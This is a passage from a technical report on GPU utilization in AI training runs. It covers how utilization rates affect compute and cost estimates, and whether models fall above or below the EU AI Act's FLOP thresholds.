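| Qwen3 235B | Mixture of experts | 256 H100s | FP8 | 238 | 12% |
| Qwen3 235B | Mixture of experts | 256 GB300s | MXFP8 | 974 | 19% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Mixture of experts | 64 H100s | BF16 | 163 | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Mixture of experts | 64 GB300s | BF16 | 526 | 21% |
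| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 256 GB300s | BF16 | 961 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | 256 GB300s | MXFP8 | 1,088 | 22% |

In 8-bit formats, the dense model reaches more than twice the share of peak that the other models do. Switching DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to 8 bits doubled the peak but made training only 13% faster. Real runs may do worse than these benchmarks, because NVIDIA forces tokens to spread evenly among the experts. In ordinary training, some experts get more tokens than others, and the GPUs with less to do may have to wait.

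The record is 1,648 TFLOP/s per GPU, for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 GB300s. NVIDIA's announcement does not give the number format. Utilization would be 66% if the run used BF16 and 33% if it used an 8-bit format. The lower figure is more plausible, since 66% would exceed even the dense H100 benchmarks, and NVIDIA's latest listed results for this model use MXFP8.

NVIDIA compares the record with 606 TFLOP/s in earlier GB200 tests and attributes the roughly threefold gain to the new generation of hardware. Much of that gain must come from software, because NVIDIA's benchmark page lists 1,046 TFLOP/s for the same model on GB200s. In JAX, an alternative to Megatron-LM, software changes alone raised speed on DeepSeek-V3 almost tenfold in six months, to 1,025 TFLOP/s. Utilization rose from roughly 2% to 20% of the 8-bit peak.

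In developers' reports on their own recent runs, utilization is close to the lower benchmarks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a mixture-of-experts model that the company Reflection trained in BF16 on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly. Reflection calculated this with a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, the figure for a lower-power version of the chip. With a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, MFU would be 19%. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports average utilization of about 21% and a maximum of 31% for a smaller project that used up to 512 GPUs.

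### Long contexts and reinforcement learning

Utilization usually falls in the later stages of training, when developers often extend a model's context and the GPUs have to exchange more data to share each long text. Llama 3 405B's utilization dropped from 41% to 38% when Meta extended its context to 131,072 tokens. The long-context stage of *EngGPT2* averaged 14%. Beam's MFU was 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Reflection's formula leaves out attention operations, so it may exaggerate this decline.

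Reinforcement learning lowers average utilization much more. In this stage the model generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Generation is slow because the model produces one token at a time, and the GPU has to reread the weights from memory for each one. Processing many requests together only partly offsets this. Each generated token also needs only a forward pass, which takes a third of the compute of a training token.

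Reflection used about 10,500 GPUs for roughly four weeks of reinforcement learning. For every GPU that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others generated text, so only 16–20% of the GPUs were updating the model. Reflection does not give an MFU for this stage, but if those GPUs had matched the 21% MFU of pretraining, their work would have come to just 3–4% of the whole group's peak. Counting the text generation would raise that share. The training GPUs probably ran below 21%, because they recomputed all activations on long texts, which MFU does not count, and could train only as fast as finished answers arrived.

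*EngGPT2* reports a measured MFU "well below 10%" for post-training, the refinement that follows the main training stages. It gives a total of 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP over 4,000 GPU-hours, which works out to about 25 TFLOP/s per GPU.

### Interruptions

MFU normally covers only the time when training steps are running, so it leaves out the time large runs lose to crashes. Reflection kept unusually detailed records of these losses for Beam, whose pretraining lasted 21.9 days and restarted 103 times. The median restart took 9.7 minutes to get back to the first training step, and about half of that time went to detecting the fault and rescheduling the job. Training speed then took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching that level.

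Reflection reports this loss in two figures. Slow recoveries reduced average MFU from 21% to 18%. Stoppages, repeated steps and 1.7 days when the cluster did other work reduced "goodput", the share of elapsed time spent on steps that counted toward the final model, to 77%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of peak for the whole period.

The token count provides a rough check on the 14% from the logs. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6 × parameters × tokens is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6,144 GPUs would have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP running at peak for 21.9 days. The ratio is 13%. An outsider who knew the dates and the number of GPUs and used the 21% would have overestimated the training compute by more than half.

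These losses can shrink quickly. Reflection relaunched the run for its last 3.4 days with fixes to its fault detection, alerts and checkpoint schedule, and goodput rose to 92.3%.

### Whole fleets

Averages across a company's chips include experiments, badly configured jobs and, in some cases, idle time. Pedersen and colleagues found that training MFU on NVIDIA's internal clusters averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. Only about a fifth of workloads reported MFU, and some of those used faulty formulas, so the true average could be quite different.

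Some of the waste comes from simple mistakes. One team at NVIDIA was training a robotics model on 256 H100s with a debugging option switched on by accident. The option made the GPUs wait for extra checks that ran through the CPUs. Utilization rose by a factor of 2.5 once the team removed it.

xAI has the lowest published MFU of any major developer. The Information reported in 2026 that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and an MFU of about 11%, citing a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that rate appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40%. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes the memo, in which xAI's president Michael Nicolls called training performance "embarrassingly low" and said he planned to improve it significantly within two months.

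It is unclear what the 11% covers. If it is ordinary MFU, it measures jobs only while they run, and xAI's software or network was performing badly. But The Information attributes the figure to researchers using many GPUs in a burst and then leaving them less busy while they study the results, which suggests a broader average. The report also does not establish that all 500,000 GPUs were training models. A company may rent some of its chips to competitors. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026 SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February, was earning more than half its money by renting AI computing power to those two companies.

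## How do forecasters turn GPU-hours into training compute, and how large is the error?

Forecasters multiply GPU-hours by a chip's peak speed and by a utilization rate, which they usually have to assume. For a large dense language model on known hardware, a sensible assumption is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of two. The error can reach threefold for mixture-of-experts models, and it seems to be about tenfold for one small model that EU officials used as an example.

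### From GPU-hours to FLOP

In the ImageGPT example, 2,500 V100-days is 2.16 × 10⁸ GPU-seconds. At the V100's peak of 125 TFLOP/s, that would be 2.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the assumed utilization of 0.3 reduces it to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Epoch AI explained in its 2022 guide why it used 0.3. It would normally have assumed 30–40%, but it chose the low end because the V100's Tensor Cores reach 125 TFLOP/s only if the network has a suitable shape (for instance, matrix dimensions that are multiples of eight).

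Forecasters use the same formula for projections. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters*. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster would do about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilization, or 1.5 × 10²⁶ at 20%. *Vladimir_Nesov's Shortform* on LessWrong gives the equivalent figure for one H100, about 10²¹ FLOP a month at 40% utilization.

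Solving the formula for utilization shows whether a published estimate is plausible. SemiAnalysis estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on roughly 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, which implies a utilization of 40–44%. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, cites a report of about 25,000 A100s, which would imply 32–35% for the same compute and duration.

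### Where the assumed rates come from

In 2018 OpenAI assumed 33% utilization for GPUs and 17% for CPUs, "based on our own experience", unless it knew more about a particular run. Five of its worked examples include enough detail to calculate the actual rate. It was 32% for AlexNet and the image classifier VGG, 24% for Neural Architecture Search, 46% for the translation model Seq2Seq and 61% for the speech recognizer DeepSpeech2. (OpenAI's printed operation count for Seq2Seq is lower than the product of its own factors, and would give 30%.) So 33% was a reasonable guess for a typical run, but the individual rates differ by up to a factor of 2.5.

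Two years later, in a draft report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra assumed 10% utilization for developers who don't "optimize hard" and 25% for large projects that do. Epoch notes that these were subjective estimates.

Epoch's 2022 guide recommended 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks, on the grounds that big models lose more time moving data between chips. Its evidence included Hobbhahn's 30–75%, OpenAI's and Cotra's assumptions, published rates from 25% for GPT-3 to 39% for Google's GShard, and a suggestion from Stella Biderman of EleutherAI that 40% was achievable on A100s. If Hobbhahn's rates do need doubling, the 30% for language models would hardly change, because it has better support from runs on many GPUs. The 40% relies more on his experiment.

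The guide also contains the assumption about number formats that makes Hobbhahn's own figures doubtful. It says that PyTorch has switched to FP16 automatically on supported hardware since mid-2020, but users have to turn this feature on. An estimator who followed the guide could therefore use a 16-bit peak for a 32-bit run. On an H100, the 16-bit peak is twice the TF32 peak and about 15 times the ordinary FP32 peak.

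Epoch AI now gives 30–50% as the typical utilization rate for large distributed runs. When a model's rate is missing, it estimates one from comparable models of the same period. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60% for language models.

Denain and Wu made the lowest recent utilization assumptions in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), a study for Epoch. They used 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but, they say, slower memory and links between chips. Their range also fits the mixture-of-experts runs that reach only about 20% on better hardware. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives 5–20% and the appendix 1–10%. On the logarithmic scale they used, the midpoints of these ranges are 10% and about 3%, so it matters which range they used in their simulation.

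### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu wanted to know how much of their research computing budgets the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai spent on the final training runs of released models. They had estimates in FLOP and needed dollars, which puts utilization in the denominator:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

At 35% utilization, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H800s would need about 800,000 GPU-hours and cost $1.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. At 15%, it would need 1.9 million GPU-hours and cost $3.7 million. Assuming too high a utilization therefore leads forecasters to underestimate cost when they start from FLOP, but to overestimate compute when they start from GPU-hours.

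Anyone who knows the GPU-hours can estimate cost without assuming a utilization rate. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this in one of its methods, multiplying chip-hours by the rental price. The cost estimate will be wrong if an estimator converts hours to FLOP at one utilization rate and FLOP to dollars at another. Using 40% for the first conversion and 23%, roughly the middle of Denain and Wu's pretraining range, for the second would overstate the cost by a factor of 1.7. Denain and Wu took most of their FLOP figures from Epoch's database, so this error could affect any model whose compute Epoch had estimated from GPU-hours.

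Their main finding can still hold with an error of that size. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's spending on research computing and 12.3% of Z.ai's. If true utilization was half what they assumed, both shares would double, but MiniMax's would still be only 45%.

These are shares of spending, but the final runs' shares of FLOP are probably higher. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If MiniMax's experiments ran at half the utilization of its final runs, the final runs' 22.6% of spending would correspond to about 37% of the FLOP.

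### How large is the error?

An estimator who assumes 50% utilization gets 1.7 times as much compute as one who assumes 30%. Other unknowns can matter more:

| What the estimator does not know | Range | Highest estimate ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization, typical range from Epoch AI | 30–50% | 1.7 |
| Utilization in pretraining on H800s, from Denain and Wu | 15–35% | 2.3 |
| Utilization, typical range from Erben and colleagues | 20–60% | 3 |
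| Number format and use of Tensor Cores on a V100 | – | 4 |
| Utilization in reinforcement learning, both of Denain and Wu's ranges together | 1–20% | 20 |

The factor of four comes from MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported a week of training on one V100, but they didn't report the number format or whether they used the Tensor Cores.

Epoch grades each database entry by the width of its 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An entry can be Confident even if Epoch had to assume the utilization, but MedBERT is graded Likely because its format is unknown. GPT-4 is Speculative because Epoch had only secondhand reports of the hardware and duration.

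The Confident grade allows an error of up to a factor of 3, which is generous for dense models, since an assumed utilization of 40% stays within that range as long as true utilization is above 13%. Some recent runs come close to that limit. For example, Reflection's Beam averaged 13–14% of peak over its whole pretraining period, including interruptions.

Comparing the two estimation methods gives a more direct measure of the error. In 2022 Epoch estimated a few models both ways, and the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Erben and colleagues report an average difference of a factor of 1.4 ± 0.68 for 23 models in Epoch's database. These figures probably understate the error for models about which less is known, because both comparisons rely on developers who disclosed a lot. If a developer also reported its MFU, the two methods are not independent. MFU is calculated from an operation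 count, so using it in the hardware formula largely returns that count.

### Which side of 10²⁵?

A 1.7-fold error matters most near a legal threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European authorities, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

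An H100 running at its 16-bit peak would need 2.8 million hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. It would need 5.6 million hours at 50% utilization and 9.4 million at 30%. A run of between 5.6 and 9.4 million H100-hours can therefore fall on either side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, depending on the assumed utilization. For example, 7 million hours (about 3,200 H100s for three months) comes to 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

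For example, an outsider who assumed 40% utilization for the Beam model's pretraining period would have estimated 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. But counting operations gives only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The largest runs are so big that a plausible error in assumed utilization wouldn't change whether they exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. The projected run on 100,000 H100s would stay below that threshold only if utilization were under 1.3%.

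### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate their compute with either method. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026 and sent its first requests for information on August 24.

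The hardware method uses the usual formula, C = N · L · H · U, which multiplies the number of chips, duration, peak speed and average utilization. In the provider's best judgment, the true figure must be within 30% of the reported estimate. A provider who assumes 50% utilization therefore stays within the margin only if the true rate is between 35% and 65%. An assumption of 40% allows true rates from 28% to 52%, which covers Epoch's typical range but not a mixture-of-experts run at 20%.

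The Commission does not specify which kind of utilization U is, but providers need not count activations that they recompute to save memory, so U should be MFU rather than HFU. If a provider used HFU with full recomputation, the excess would be 25% of the reported figure. That is within the margin but leaves little room for other errors.

U must also be an average over the whole duration, including any stoppages counted in L. Erben and colleagues expected hardware failures to have a minimal effect, citing an estimated 1% loss of utilization for Llama 3. Beam lost far more, so applying its 21% MFU to the whole period would put the estimate outside the 30% margin.

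The Commission wants providers to count the forward passes that generate non-public training data, including data they later discard. This seems to cover the answers a model generates during reinforcement learning. If it does, an estimate based on a utilization rate measured only on the GPUs that update the model will leave out part of the training compute.

Providers can manage most of these problems because they can measure their own utilization and usually know their parameter and token counts. Outsiders often don't know the utilization or the counts.

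### Testing the Commission's own example

The Commission's guidelines include compute estimates for eight unnamed small models. The Commission used these estimates to set a different threshold, 10²³ FLOP of training compute, above which a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as "general-purpose". It counted operations for six of the eight models. For the other two, Models B and H, it used GPU-hours and assumed 50% utilization without giving a reason.

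Model H is a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 hours of training on H100s. Those details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. Meta's model card, reproduced on NousResearch's *Llama-3.2-1B* page, also gives the exact size, 1.23 billion parameters, and up to 9 trillion pretraining tokens. That is enough to try both methods:

- From the hardware: 370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP (the Commission gives 6.5 × 10²³)
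- From the operations: 6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

The second figure is a new calculation from the card, not one that the Commission or Meta published. It is a tenth of the first and implies a utilization of about 5%. The count leaves out part of the attention computation, which is a larger share of the total in a small model. At this model's width of 2,048 and a context of 8,000 tokens, including it would increase the count by about half and raise the implied utilization to 7–8%.

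Distillation could explain only part of the gap. Meta trained the model partly to match the outputs of two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The model card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating those outputs, separately from the 370,000 hours of training, and that time served both the 1B model and a 3B one. Even if all of it had gone to the 1B model at 50% utilization, it would have added only about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and the total would still be a third of the Commission's estimate. The Commission also lets providers leave out the compute used to train the larger models.

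If Meta trained the 3B model on as many tokens as the 1B model, the 3B model needed 2.6 times as many operations but took only 24% more GPU time. Dividing the extra operations by the extra time gives a utilization of 33%, which looks normal. This would make sense if about 310,000 of the GPU-hours for each model went to work that did not depend on its final size. Meta may have spent those hours handling the larger models' outputs at every token, or spent some of them training a bigger network before pruning it, since the card mentions pruning. If Meta did train a bigger network first, the operation count is too low and the Commission's error is smaller than tenfold. Two models are too few to confirm either explanation.

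Erben and colleagues suggested taking the harmonic mean of the two methods' estimates, which is closer to the lower one. For this model it would give 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a figure neither method supports. They also recommend a more detailed count when the methods disagree strongly, which is better advice here.

The Commission estimated that Model H used the most compute of the eight examples, but the operation count puts it last and below the 10²³ FLOP threshold. The result for Model B, an image generator, also depends on the assumed utilization. Its 200,000 A100-hours exceed 10²³ FLOP only if utilization was above 46%. The threshold itself is better supported, because the Commission's operation counts for five of six models are between 1.3 and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.
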